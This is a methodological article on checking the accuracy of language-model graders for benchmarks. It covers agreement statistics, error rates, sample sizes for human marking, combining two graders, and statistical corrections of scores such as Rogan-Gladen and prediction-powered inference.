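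Percent agreement does limit the gap between the grader's score and the human score. The gap can't exceed the share of answers on which they disagree, and it reaches that limit when all the errors go the same way. With 93% agreement, the gap can be at most 7 points, which is what the lenient grader produces. With 99% agreement, it can be at most 1 point, regardless of kappa.

Kappa and pi have their own weakness, because they depend on how many of the answers are right. Take a good grader that marks 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly:

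| Share of answers that are right | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 98% | 95% | 0.41 |

On the easiest test, this grader has a lower kappa than the lenient one above. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the share of right answers, and a fixed pass mark such as 0.8 would reject good graders on easy benchmarks.

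Kappa can also be low when human graders agree closely with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three people's ratings agreed closely, but kappa and a related statistic were between 0.09 and 0.14. Almost every rating was at the top of the scale, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the share of right answers, provided the answers are otherwise of the same kind. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates for each line of a marking checklist instead of one reliability figure for the whole checklist. For a benchmark, the full two-by-two table is the most useful thing to calculate, with kappa or pi as a supplement.

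### High agreement and wrong scores

*Judging the Judges* is now mainly of historical interest, because its graders are from 2024 and earlier. But it shows how much a good agreement figure can hide. The researchers graded nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions, using language models from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo, and compared the verdicts with human marks. Three people first marked 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so one person marked each of the remaining answers. (Each marker's own vote counted towards the majority, which raises that figure a little.)

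The three best graders, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, had a Scott's pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Most of the others scored far lower on this measure, even with percent agreement above 80%. The paper reports that graders with over 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off in their scores. A grader can't be that far off on a single set of answers if it agrees with humans on over 90% of them, but if its agreement is an average across several systems, it can be further off on one of them.

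Two graders with almost the same pi could also err in opposite directions. In the paper's table of scores, Llama 3 70B scored all nine systems higher than the human graders did, and GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine lower.

The researchers describe most of their graders as lenient. They modelled each grader as following the human marks some of the time and guessing the rest, then estimated how often it marked an answer "correct" when guessing. The estimate was 90% for Llama 3 70B and 69% for GPT-4 Turbo. By these estimates, Llama 3 70B accepts about 12% of wrong answers and rejects about 1% of right ones.

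Underspecified answers caused many of the graders' errors. The researchers sorted one system's wrong answers by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 2% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but 66% of the underspecified ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 3% and 77%. The rates for underspecified answers are close to the 63% that penfieldlabs found for vague answers on LoCoMo, although this study used different questions, different graders and answers from a real system.

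The graders may have broken the rule on underspecified answers because it wasn't in their prompt. The prompt that the paper prints for its main experiment asks whether the response is correct given the references and doesn't mention underspecified answers. When a separate experiment added the written rules to the prompt, agreement with human graders rose slightly for the best graders and fell for the weaker ones, so the missing rule probably explains only part of the leniency.

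A grader that agrees poorly with humans can still rank systems well if its error rates are similar for all of them. A rule that accepts any answer containing a reference string had an agreement score (pi) of only 0.64 and scored every system 10 to 22 points too low. But its errors were similar enough across systems that its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.93 when Llama 3 70B was the grader.

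A larger and more recent study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The graders chose the better of two responses, which is a different task from answer matching. On MT-Bench, where experts had judged the same pairs, every grader's percent agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

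Correcting for chance can't fully explain this gap, although the paper presents it as the explanation. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first response, second response and tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48, which would require chance agreement of 71%. The likely reason is that the percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where one response in each pair is the accepted choice, the average gap was only about 10 points. The advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, but subtracting 34 to 41 points from another benchmark's agreement figure would be a mistake.

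In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, so a grader's good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated a test (a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but it changed its choice on 19% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. All these models ran with reasoning off or kept to a minimum, and they might do better with it on.

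Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a five-step validation protocol. Some of the steps need changing when the grader sees only one candidate answer:

| Step in the protocol | Equivalent for answer matching |
|---|---|
| Report kappa or a similar statistic next to percent agreement | The same, plus both error rates |
| Show each pair of responses in both orders | Shuffle the list of reference answers, if there is more than one |
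| Repeat the grading at least three times with caching off | The same |
| Test on at least two benchmarks of different kinds | Mark a sample from the benchmark in question |
| If repeat runs agree almost perfectly, check for a preference for one position | If repeat runs agree almost perfectly, run a wrong-answer test |

Shuffling the references is worth the small effort because *Judging the Judges* found that graders, especially smaller ones, were more likely to accept an answer when the matching reference came early in the list. The protocol's main omission is separate figures for false acceptances and false rejections. Without them, someone could complete all five original steps and not notice that the grader is lenient.

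### How many answers people must mark

Many checks are too small to tell a good grader from a mediocre one. If a grader matches the human mark on 23 of 24 answers, agreement is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 99.9%. The false acceptance rate is even less certain. If 6 of the 24 answers were wrong and the grader accepted one of them, the interval for that rate runs from 0.4% to 64%.

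How precisely the false acceptance rate can be estimated depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample. As in a wrong-answer test, if the grader accepts none of 60 wrong answers, the upper limit on the rate is about 5% at 95% confidence. For n wrong answers without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If the grader makes a few errors, the sample has to be larger to support the same claim. The last three columns show how many answers people must mark, on average, to find the required number of wrong ones.

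| Wrong answers the grader accepts | Wrong answers needed to keep the limit at 5% | Answers to mark if 60% are right | If 80% are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 148 | 295 | 590 |
| 1 | 93 | 233 | 465 | 930 |
| 2 | 124 | 310 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 3 | 153 | 383 | 765 | 1,530 |

Checking the grader on a strong system's answers takes people a lot of marking, mostly of answers that are obviously right. One way to save time is to first separate the answers that exactly match a reference from the rest. Nearly all the exact matches will be right, so people can mark a small sample of those and a large sample of the others. They then weight each group's results by its share of all the answers.

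Splitting by the grader's own verdict also works, but it is easy to misread. In the lenient example above, about 7% of the 970 accepted answers would turn out to be wrong, which sounds mild. The false acceptance rate is nevertheless 70%, because those few answers are most of the wrong ones. Write a for the share of answers that the grader accepted, f for the share of accepted answers that people mark wrong, and r for the share of rejected answers that people mark right. Then:

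false acceptance rate = a × f / (a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − r))

Here a is 0.97, f is 0.072 and r is 0, which gives 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03), or 70%.

If the answers are split by the grader's verdict, someone other than the human markers should handle the verdicts and shuffle the accepted and rejected answers together, so that the markers can't tell which are which. The sample should also exclude any answers used to revise the grading instruction. The human marks can later serve as a calibration set for correcting the benchmark's scores.

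### Why the answers must come from the systems under test

A large sample can still mislead if it leaves out the kind of answers the grader misjudges. In *Judging the Judges*, Llama 3.1 70B came within 2 points of the human score for eight of the nine systems it graded. For the ninth, Llama 2 13B Chat, it gave a score of 64.75%, while human graders gave 56.5%. A check on only the other eight systems would have made this grader look excellent.

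This error also changed the ranking. By human marks, Llama 2 13B Chat was 4 points behind a version of Mistral 7B, but all three of the best graders put it ahead. Its answers must have looked unusual, since it scored only 0.25% on exact match. The human marks for this system could be wrong instead, since only one person marked each answer, but the disagreement is still a reason to check each system separately.

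Nagl and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their 45 graded solutions to law exam problems consist of 15 written by people, 15 by people using AI tools and 15 by models alone. They used a substitution test, devised by Calderon and colleagues, which asks whether a grader could take the place of one of the human reviewers:

1. Set one reviewer aside, and look at the solutions that this person graded.
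2. For each solution, check whether the grader's score or this reviewer's score is closer to the scores of the other reviewers.
3. The grader wins against this reviewer if the data rule out that the reviewer is closer more often by 15 percentage points or more. The margin allows for the fact that a model is much cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat for every reviewer. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

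GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on the 30 solutions that people had written with or without AI, so it passed. On the 15 model-written solutions, it beat none. If the researchers had checked it only on the solutions people wrote, they would have approved it for its intended use, grading model-written solutions.

The sample is too small to establish this difference. The 95% interval for the share of reviewers beaten on the human-written solutions is 0.15 to 0.95, and a win was harder to prove on the model-written solutions because there were only 15. But the smaller sample may not fully explain the difference. On average, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer set aside in 62% of comparisons on human-written solutions and 41% on model-written ones.

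Another grader's scores in the same study are stronger evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions an average of 7 points higher than the human reviewers did, and model-written solutions 18 points higher. For Qwen3.5 397B, the differences were 9 and 17 points. GPT-5.4-mini's average was within half a point of the reviewers' on both sets, so the problem depends on the grader. These scores are for long essays, and the size of the effect may differ for short factual answers.

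### When competent people disagree

Some disagreement comes from unclear rules, for example about whether "December" is precise enough. The benchmark's authors can make the rule explicit, and the two people can then mark the affected answers again. Any disagreement that remains comes from the question itself, and choosing a single correct mark in those cases makes the grader's error rate look more certain than it is.

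German law exams are an extreme case of disagreement between human graders. Nagl and colleagues describe an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within a point of the exam's mean. In *BenGER* itself, the three reviewers' scores for a solution spanned 24 points out of 100 on average.

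When human graders disagree, the choice of human grader can determine whether a model grader looks lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model graders with clinicians on 50 items, on whether a model had responded appropriately when it lacked the facts it needed. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the responses, and all four model graders approved more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The same graders would have looked less lenient against a more generous clinician. A comparison with only one clinician could not have shown how much of the gap came from the graders.

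The average of several human graders is a better standard than any one of them. In *BenGER*, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and the average of three reviewers reached 0.84. Averaging works for scores, but a majority vote on right or wrong does not show whether the graders disagreed.

It is fairer to compare the grader with the whole group, as the substitution test does. Suppose five people mark an answer, and three accept it and two reject it. Each person who accepts it agrees with two of the other four, and each person who rejects it agrees with one, so the average agreement is 40%. A grader that rejects the answer also agrees with 40% of the rest on average when each person is left out in turn. The majority vote would count this grader as wrong, but it agrees with the others as often as the average member of the group does. Over a whole sample, the comparison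 is between the grader's average agreement with people and people's average agreement with each other.

Most benchmark developers can't afford five human markers per answer. A cheaper approach is to have two people mark everything, bring in more people only for the answers still in dispute, and calculate the error rates twice, counting any answers that remain disputed first as right and then as wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 5 of 100 answers that everyone considers wrong, and also accepts all 10 answers on which people remain split. Its false acceptance rate is 5% if those 10 answers count as right, and 15 out of 110, or almost 14%, if they count as wrong. If both rates are acceptable, the dispute doesn't matter. If only the lower one is acceptable, the developers should rewrite or drop the disputed questions before they change the grader.

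## Adding a second grader

Human marking is slow, so many papers check a grader by running it again or having another model grade the same answers. Both checks are quick and useful, but neither can replace human marks.

| Check on the same answers | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same grader again | How much its verdicts vary by chance | Errors it makes every time |
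| Run a different model | How much the score depends on the choice of grader | Errors that both models make |
| Ask people | Whether the verdicts are right | Errors in the rules or sources that people rely on |

### Repeating the same grader

Feng and colleagues graded answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ran the same model twice, its grades for an answer differed by 0.014 to 0.021 on average, depending on the grading method. When they switched from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to GPT-6.1 Terra, the grades differed by 0.020 to 0.033. Their own method, FactForm, was the most consistent between runs and the least consistent between models, so consistency between runs is a poor guide to whether another model would give similar grades.

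Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not systematic error. A majority vote over repeated runs can make systematic error worse. If a grader accepts a certain vague answer in 80% of runs, the majority of three runs will accept it about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving the software around language models, graded LoCoMo by majority vote over three runs. Regrading two of the paper's systems for a separate comparison raised one score from 71.5% to 72.5% and the other from 74.9% to 76.3%. The gap between them barely changed, but a one-point difference between scores that were graded separately could be noise even with majority voting.

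### Requiring both graders to accept

One fix for a lenient grader is to add a second grader and count an answer as correct only if both accept it. Suppose each grader accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of wrong answers, but if they accept the same wrong answers, the rate stays at 30%.

The rule can also reject more of the right answers. If each grader has a sensitivity of 95%, the pair rejects 5% of right answers when both graders reject the same ones, 9.75% when their errors are independent, and 10% when they never reject the same one.

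Real graders usually fall between these extremes. The correlation between their errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two graders that each accept a share a of wrong answers:

share of wrong answers that both accept = a² + φ × a × (1 − a)

### How far models share errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this correlation for every pair of nine graders on about 1,000 items. It averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The "two effective votes" in the title come from the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ), which gives the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as n correlated ones. For nine graders and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18.

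The next table applies the measured correlations to the two graders above. The last two columns give the scores under the "both must accept" rule for systems that are right 60% and 90% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Score if 60% are right | Score if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0% | 9.8% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.16 (lowest pair) | 12.4% | 9.0% | 59.6% | 83.2% |
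| 0.39 (average) | 17.2% | 7.9% | 62.1% | 84.6% |
| 0.60 (highest pair) | 21.7% | 6.9% | 64.5% | 86.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 30.0% | 5.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |

The bottom row also shows the result of using one grader alone. At the average correlation, adding the second grader reduces the false acceptance rate from 30% to 17%, about 60% of the improvement that independent errors would give. This makes the weaker system's score much more accurate, but the stronger system's score goes from 1.5 points too low to 5.4 points too low.

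A strict grader needs the opposite rule, which counts an answer as correct if either grader accepts it. This rule would suit the grader that Yu and colleagues checked on LoCoMo, which rejected about 12% of correct answers and accepted almost no wrong ones.

The correlations come from a different labelling task, in which "contradiction" was a possible label, so they are only a rough guide to answer matching. Other studies also find shared errors, though they tested models on answering questions, not grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, which is a good reason to choose a second grader from another developer. But errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so two strong graders may make the same mistakes even if they come from different developers.

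In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Shared mistakes matter most in reference-free grading, where two graders that would both give the same wrong answer are likely to mark it correct.

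A reference answer makes graders rely less on their own knowledge, but it can also cause them to make the same errors. If the reference list omits a correct answer, every grader that sees only the list may reject that answer. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging graders cannot remove this error. Giving two graders the same loose instruction can also lead them to make the same mistakes. On LoCoMo, both graders would use the same 99 faulty references, so they could agree perfectly on those questions and both be wrong.

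For the same reason, choosing a grader because it agrees with other models is risky. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four models from different developers judge 300 conversations, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 22% of them. The paper kept Qwen3.5-397B as its grader because it was the cheapest and its average agreement with the others was within half a point of the highest. That is a sensible way to avoid an unusual grader, but it doesn't show that Qwen was the most accurate.

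### Majority votes and vetoes

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, tested larger panels of graders. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. People also marked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the least valid feedback (83.8%). The graders saw the program, the test results and a proposed fix, but had no reference feedback to compare with, and many different comments could be valid. Because this task differs from answer matching, the rates can't be used to estimate how often a grader with a good reference answer accepts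 wrong answers.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the verdicts. The table gives the error in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four graders, after repairing the data | 2.8 |
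| Regression on human labels | 1.2 |

Each of the first four figures is the largest error for any of the six models. Majority voting did badly at first mainly because graders often returned verdicts in the wrong format, and the rule counted a missing verdict as a vote against the feedback. The project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, reports only the 14.8-point error for majority voting, which makes the method look worse than it was on the repaired data.

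The veto's small error is also misleading. The veto still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback, compared with 81% for the majority vote. Its scores were accurate because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, which offset the invalid feedback it accepted. These errors cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid, by the formula in the first section, and the true share was between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of the six models. At the same error rates, a system that is right 60% of the time on a benchmark would score 85%.

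The researchers also used the human labels to set the veto threshold at four votes. A threshold chosen this way tends to look better on those labels than on new data. They tested the regression, which uses human labels to estimate and correct for each grader's error rates, more fairly by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. But the regression's 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, so comparing it with the veto's largest error exaggerates the regression's advantage.

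The 14 graders unanimously accepted about a quarter of the invalid feedback (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). If each grader had independently rejected 20% of the invalid feedback, they would have unanimously accepted only about 4% of it (0.8¹⁴). No voting rule can reject feedback that every grader accepts, so adding similar graders would have helped little.

### Regrading saved answers on memory benchmarks

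Regrading takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require running the tested systems again. *User as Code* compared Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders on 7,700 saved answers, 4,200 from LoCoMo and 3,500 from LongMemEval, to check whether Gemini was favouring its own work, since it had also written the answers. Claude's scores were 2 to 6 points lower on LoCoMo but less than 2 points lower on LongMemEval, where the ranking of the systems also stayed the same. The paper suggests that the graders agreed more on LongMemEval because its answers are more often copied word for word from the conversation.

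The two graders agreed on 90% to 93% of each system's LoCoMo answers, but the agreement rate varied with Gemini's verdict. The counts below follow from the published scores and agreement rates, with 600 answers per system. "Full context" is a baseline that gives the answering model the whole conversation.

| System | Overall agreement | Accepted by Gemini | Of these, rejected by Claude | Rejected by Gemini | Of these, accepted by Claude |
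|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 93.0% | 479 | 28 (6%) | 121 | 14 (12%) |
| User as Code | 91.8% | 473 | 34 (7%) | 127 | 15 (12%) |
| A-MEM | 92.2% | 311 | 38 (12%) | 289 | 9 (3%) |
| Mem0 | 90.0% | 176 | 48 (27%) | 424 | 12 (3%) |

The graders agreed on 90% of Mem0's answers, mostly ones that both rejected, but Claude rejected more than a quarter of those that Gemini had accepted. Gemini accepted about 10% of the Mem0 answers that Claude rejected, compared with 23% for User as Code. Mem0's score still fell further than User as Code's because Mem0 had many more wrong answers for Gemini to accept.

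Claude's lower scores may be more accurate, but the regrading can't establish that. Claude could be rejecting correct answers, or both graders could be accepting the same vague ones. The two disagreed on about 360 of the 4,200 LoCoMo answers, few enough for people to read them all and see which grader was right more often.

*EvalMem* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of errors in memory systems, reports a much smaller effect. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4o as the LoCoMo grader changed the scores of seven systems by at most 0.6 points and left their order unchanged. OpenAI made both graders, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of graders from different developers. Many verdicts can also change while the score stays the same, for example if one grader accepts 100 answers that the other rejects and rejects 100 that the other accepts.

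The same paper has better evidence that its grader was accurate. GPT-5-mini matched the final human marks on 116 of 120 answers from three benchmarks. It differed on answers that mixed the right value with outdated details, hedged before guessing, or worded a time period differently from the reference answer.

Changing the grader can change scores by more than the differences between systems. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, four graders from different developers scored three methods out of 5 on 100 LoCoMo questions. All four ranked the same method first, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 1.87, while DeepSeek-v3.2 gave the worst method 1.98. Someone who compared these two scores, perhaps from separate papers, would rank the methods in the wrong order.

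### Why a stable order doesn't show that the scores are right

Two graders can rank systems in the same order and still both overstate every score. If both accept 30% of each system's wrong answers, the better system stays ahead, but a system that is right 60% of the time scores about 72%. The order may also be stable only because the systems' scores are far apart. In *User as Code*, Claude lowered the systems' LoCoMo scores by amounts that differed by at most 3.7 points, so only systems within 3.7 points of each other could have swapped places.

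Both graders can also produce the same wrong order. The first section described a system A that was right 60% of the time and a system B that was right 55% of the time but gave vaguer answers. The grader accepted 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, so A scored 61% and B almost 66%. Suppose a stricter grader with the same sensitivity accepts 8% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's. A then scores 60.2% and B 63.5%. Both scores are lower, but the worse system still ranks first.

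If the second grader changes the order of the systems, the comparison is more informative, because at least one grader must have ranked them wrongly. Benchmark maintainers shouldn't publish a firm ranking of the affected systems until people have reviewed the answers on which the graders disagree.

### A procedure for two graders

1. Choose a second grader from another developer, ideally one that made none of the systems in the ranking. Give it the wrong-answer test first, since a model that accepts nearly everything can't correct a lenient one.
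2. Before looking at any scores, write down how to combine the verdicts and what to do if a grader gives none.
3. Regrade the saved answers with the same instruction and references, so that only the model changes.
4. For each system, count the answers that both graders accept, both reject, only the first accepts and only the second accepts.
5. Have people mark all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the verdicts.
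6. Weight each group by its share of all the answers, then calculate the error rates of each grader and of the combination.

A second grader requires a rule for missing verdicts, which can be common with a new model. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers when the instructions supplied only references. If a missing verdict counts as a rejection, requiring both graders to accept would fail all of these answers. Sending them to people is safer, as is retrying them and reporting how many still have no verdict.

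The sample of agreements is needed to find errors that the graders share. Feng and colleagues set a good example in their own check, which compared FactForm with three other graders on 998 answers. People marked all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of the others, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. Each answer in the random sample therefore represented about 3.6 answers on average. Marking only the disagreements would have distorted the results for every grader. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that selecting items by disagreement can change the conclusions about a grader.

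In this invented example, two graders mark 1,000 answers. People then check every answer the graders disagree on, and 100 answers from each group the graders agree on.

| Verdicts | Answers | Checked by people | Of these, wrong | Estimated wrong answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 620 | 100 | 6 | 37 |
| Only the first accepts | 80 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the second accepts | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
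| Both reject | 280 | 100 | 98 | 274 |

About 372 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so the system's true accuracy is about 62.8%. The same counts give the result of every possible rule:

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader alone | 24.8% | 3.3% | 70% |
| Second grader alone | 11.4% | 4.9% | 64% |
| Both must accept | 10.0% | 7.3% | 62% |
| Either may accept | 26.2% | 0.9% | 72% |

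If people had checked only the disagreements, they would have found that the second grader was usually right, but they would have missed the 37 wrong answers that both graders accepted, which make up most of the second grader's false acceptances. The second grader alone is nearly as good as the strict combination at rejecting wrong answers, and it rejects fewer right ones. Replacing the first grader would be simpler and cheaper than running both on every future system.

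Benchmark makers may not know which rule is best until they have human marks. They can then use the marks for half of the questions to choose a rule and the marks for the other half to measure its error rates. If they choose the rule after seeing the systems' scores, they may favour one that helps their own system. In the example, the choice of rule changes the score by up to 10 points.

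## Correcting a score for grader error

Human marks show how often a grader errs. People can use these error rates to correct the reported score by solving the expected-score formula from the first section for the system's true accuracy.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

The formula says that p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity), where p is the reported score and θ the true accuracy. Collecting the terms with θ gives

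p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts 1 − specificity, which is the score a system with no right answers would get. The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which grader error shrinks true differences between scores, so dividing by it restores them.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 to measure how common a disease is when the screening test misses some cases and flags some healthy people. For a benchmark, a right answer corresponds to a case of the disease, and a verdict of "correct" corresponds to a positive test. Lee and colleagues proposed the same estimate for model graders, with a confidence interval and a plan for collecting the human marks.

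Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 66% of a system's answers correct. The estimated true accuracy is then θ = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60. If the same grader marked 28% correct, the formula would give an impossible estimate of −3%. Either the score was low by chance, or the grader accepts fewer of this system's wrong answers than the 30% implied by a specificity of 0.7.

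### How uncertain the corrected score is

People never know the error rates exactly, since they estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. With n test answers, m₀ wrong answers in the calibration set and m₁ right ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

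The table works out the part in square brackets for the example above, with 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 1,000 test answers | 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 | 0.000224 | 25% |
| Specificity, from 100 wrong answers | 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 | 0.000336 | 38% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 right answers | 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 | 0.000324 | 37% |

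The sum is 0.000884. Dividing by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0496, so the 95% interval is 60% ± 9.7 points. The interval for the raw score is narrower, at 66% ± 2.9 points, but it excludes 60%. Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval that works better with small samples. Here it is almost the same, running from 50.3% to 70.2%.

Three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even with an unlimited number of test answers, the interval would still be ±8.4 points. Adding calibration answers helps more than adding test answers, but it can't remove all the uncertainty, because dividing by J also increases the uncertainty in the raw score. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval with 1,000 test answers would still be ±4.9 points.

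A corrected score can therefore be further from the truth on average than the raw score. Matthias Greiner showed this for disease surveys in 2003, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If the system above were right 70% of the time, its raw score would typically be off by about 2.5 points and its corrected score by about 4.8.

### Dividing the human marks

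A weak system gives mostly wrong answers, so its corrected score depends mainly on the grader's specificity, and the calibration set should contain more wrong answers than right ones. The reverse holds for a strong system. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, which gives rough error rates, and then this ratio:

wrong answers / right answers = (1/p − 1) × √(false acceptance rate / false rejection rate)

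The ratio is an approximation for graders that make few errors. In the example it gives 94 wrong answers and 106 right ones, which is close to an equal split. The split matters more for a system that is right only 20% of the time, which the same grader would score at 42%. The table shows the interval for different splits of 200 calibration answers.

| Division | Wrong answers | Right answers | 95% interval |
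|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | ±13.2 points |
| Lee and colleagues' ratio | 141 | 59 | ±11.6 points |
| Random sample of this system's answers | 160 | 40 | ±11.2 points |
| Best possible | 172 | 28 | ±11.1 points |

A plain random sample of the system's own answers comes within a tenth of a point of the best split between right and wrong answers. It also requires the least marking, because people must mark an answer to know whether it is right, and filling a quota means marking answers that the calibration set then leaves out. Looking for wrong answers among those the grader rejected is quicker but makes the grader's specificity look too high.

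Another option is to report the human marks alone. For this weak system, 200 human marks give an interval of ±5.5 points, half as wide as the best in the table. For the system that is right 60% of the time, they give ±6.8 points, compared with ±9.7. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader does better than human marks alone, assuming an unlimited supply of test answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and just above that level the corrected grader does better only when the true accuracy is close to 50%. If both are 90%, it does better for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

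### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimate does badly compared with plain human marking because it uses the human marks only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the marked answers are a random sample of the system's answers, the share that people marked right is itself an estimate of the system's accuracy, but the formula does not use it.

Prediction-powered inference keeps it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for fields such as astronomy and proteomics, where a model's predictions supplement a small set of real measurements. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, 2024) applied it to the evaluation of AI models. For a benchmark it has four steps:

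1. Run the grader on all the system's answers.
2. Have people mark a random sample of them.
3. On that sample, subtract the human score from the grader's score.
4. Subtract this difference from the grader's score on the other answers.

θ = p − (grader's score on the sample − human score on the sample)

Suppose people mark 200 answers and find 120 right (60%), and the grader accepts 132 (66%). The grader's score on the sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 66% − 6 points = 60%, which doesn't require calculating sensitivity or specificity.

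A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

θ = human score on the sample + λ × (p − grader's score on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human marks. Software can estimate this weight from the sample, and in the example it is about 0.53. With 200 marked answers and 1,000 others, the interval is ±6.5 points for the basic method and ±5.6 for PPI++, so PPI++ is the only one of the three corrections that clearly improves on human marks alone.

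Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the basic method always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the grader is perfect. For right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest possible variance. They also tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 35 to 44 with the basic method. With Rogan-Gladen it was 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to be useful. The graders were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each set had fewer than 50 calibration votes. Answer matching with good references should give narrower intervals.

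Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, because the two methods depend on different things staying the same.

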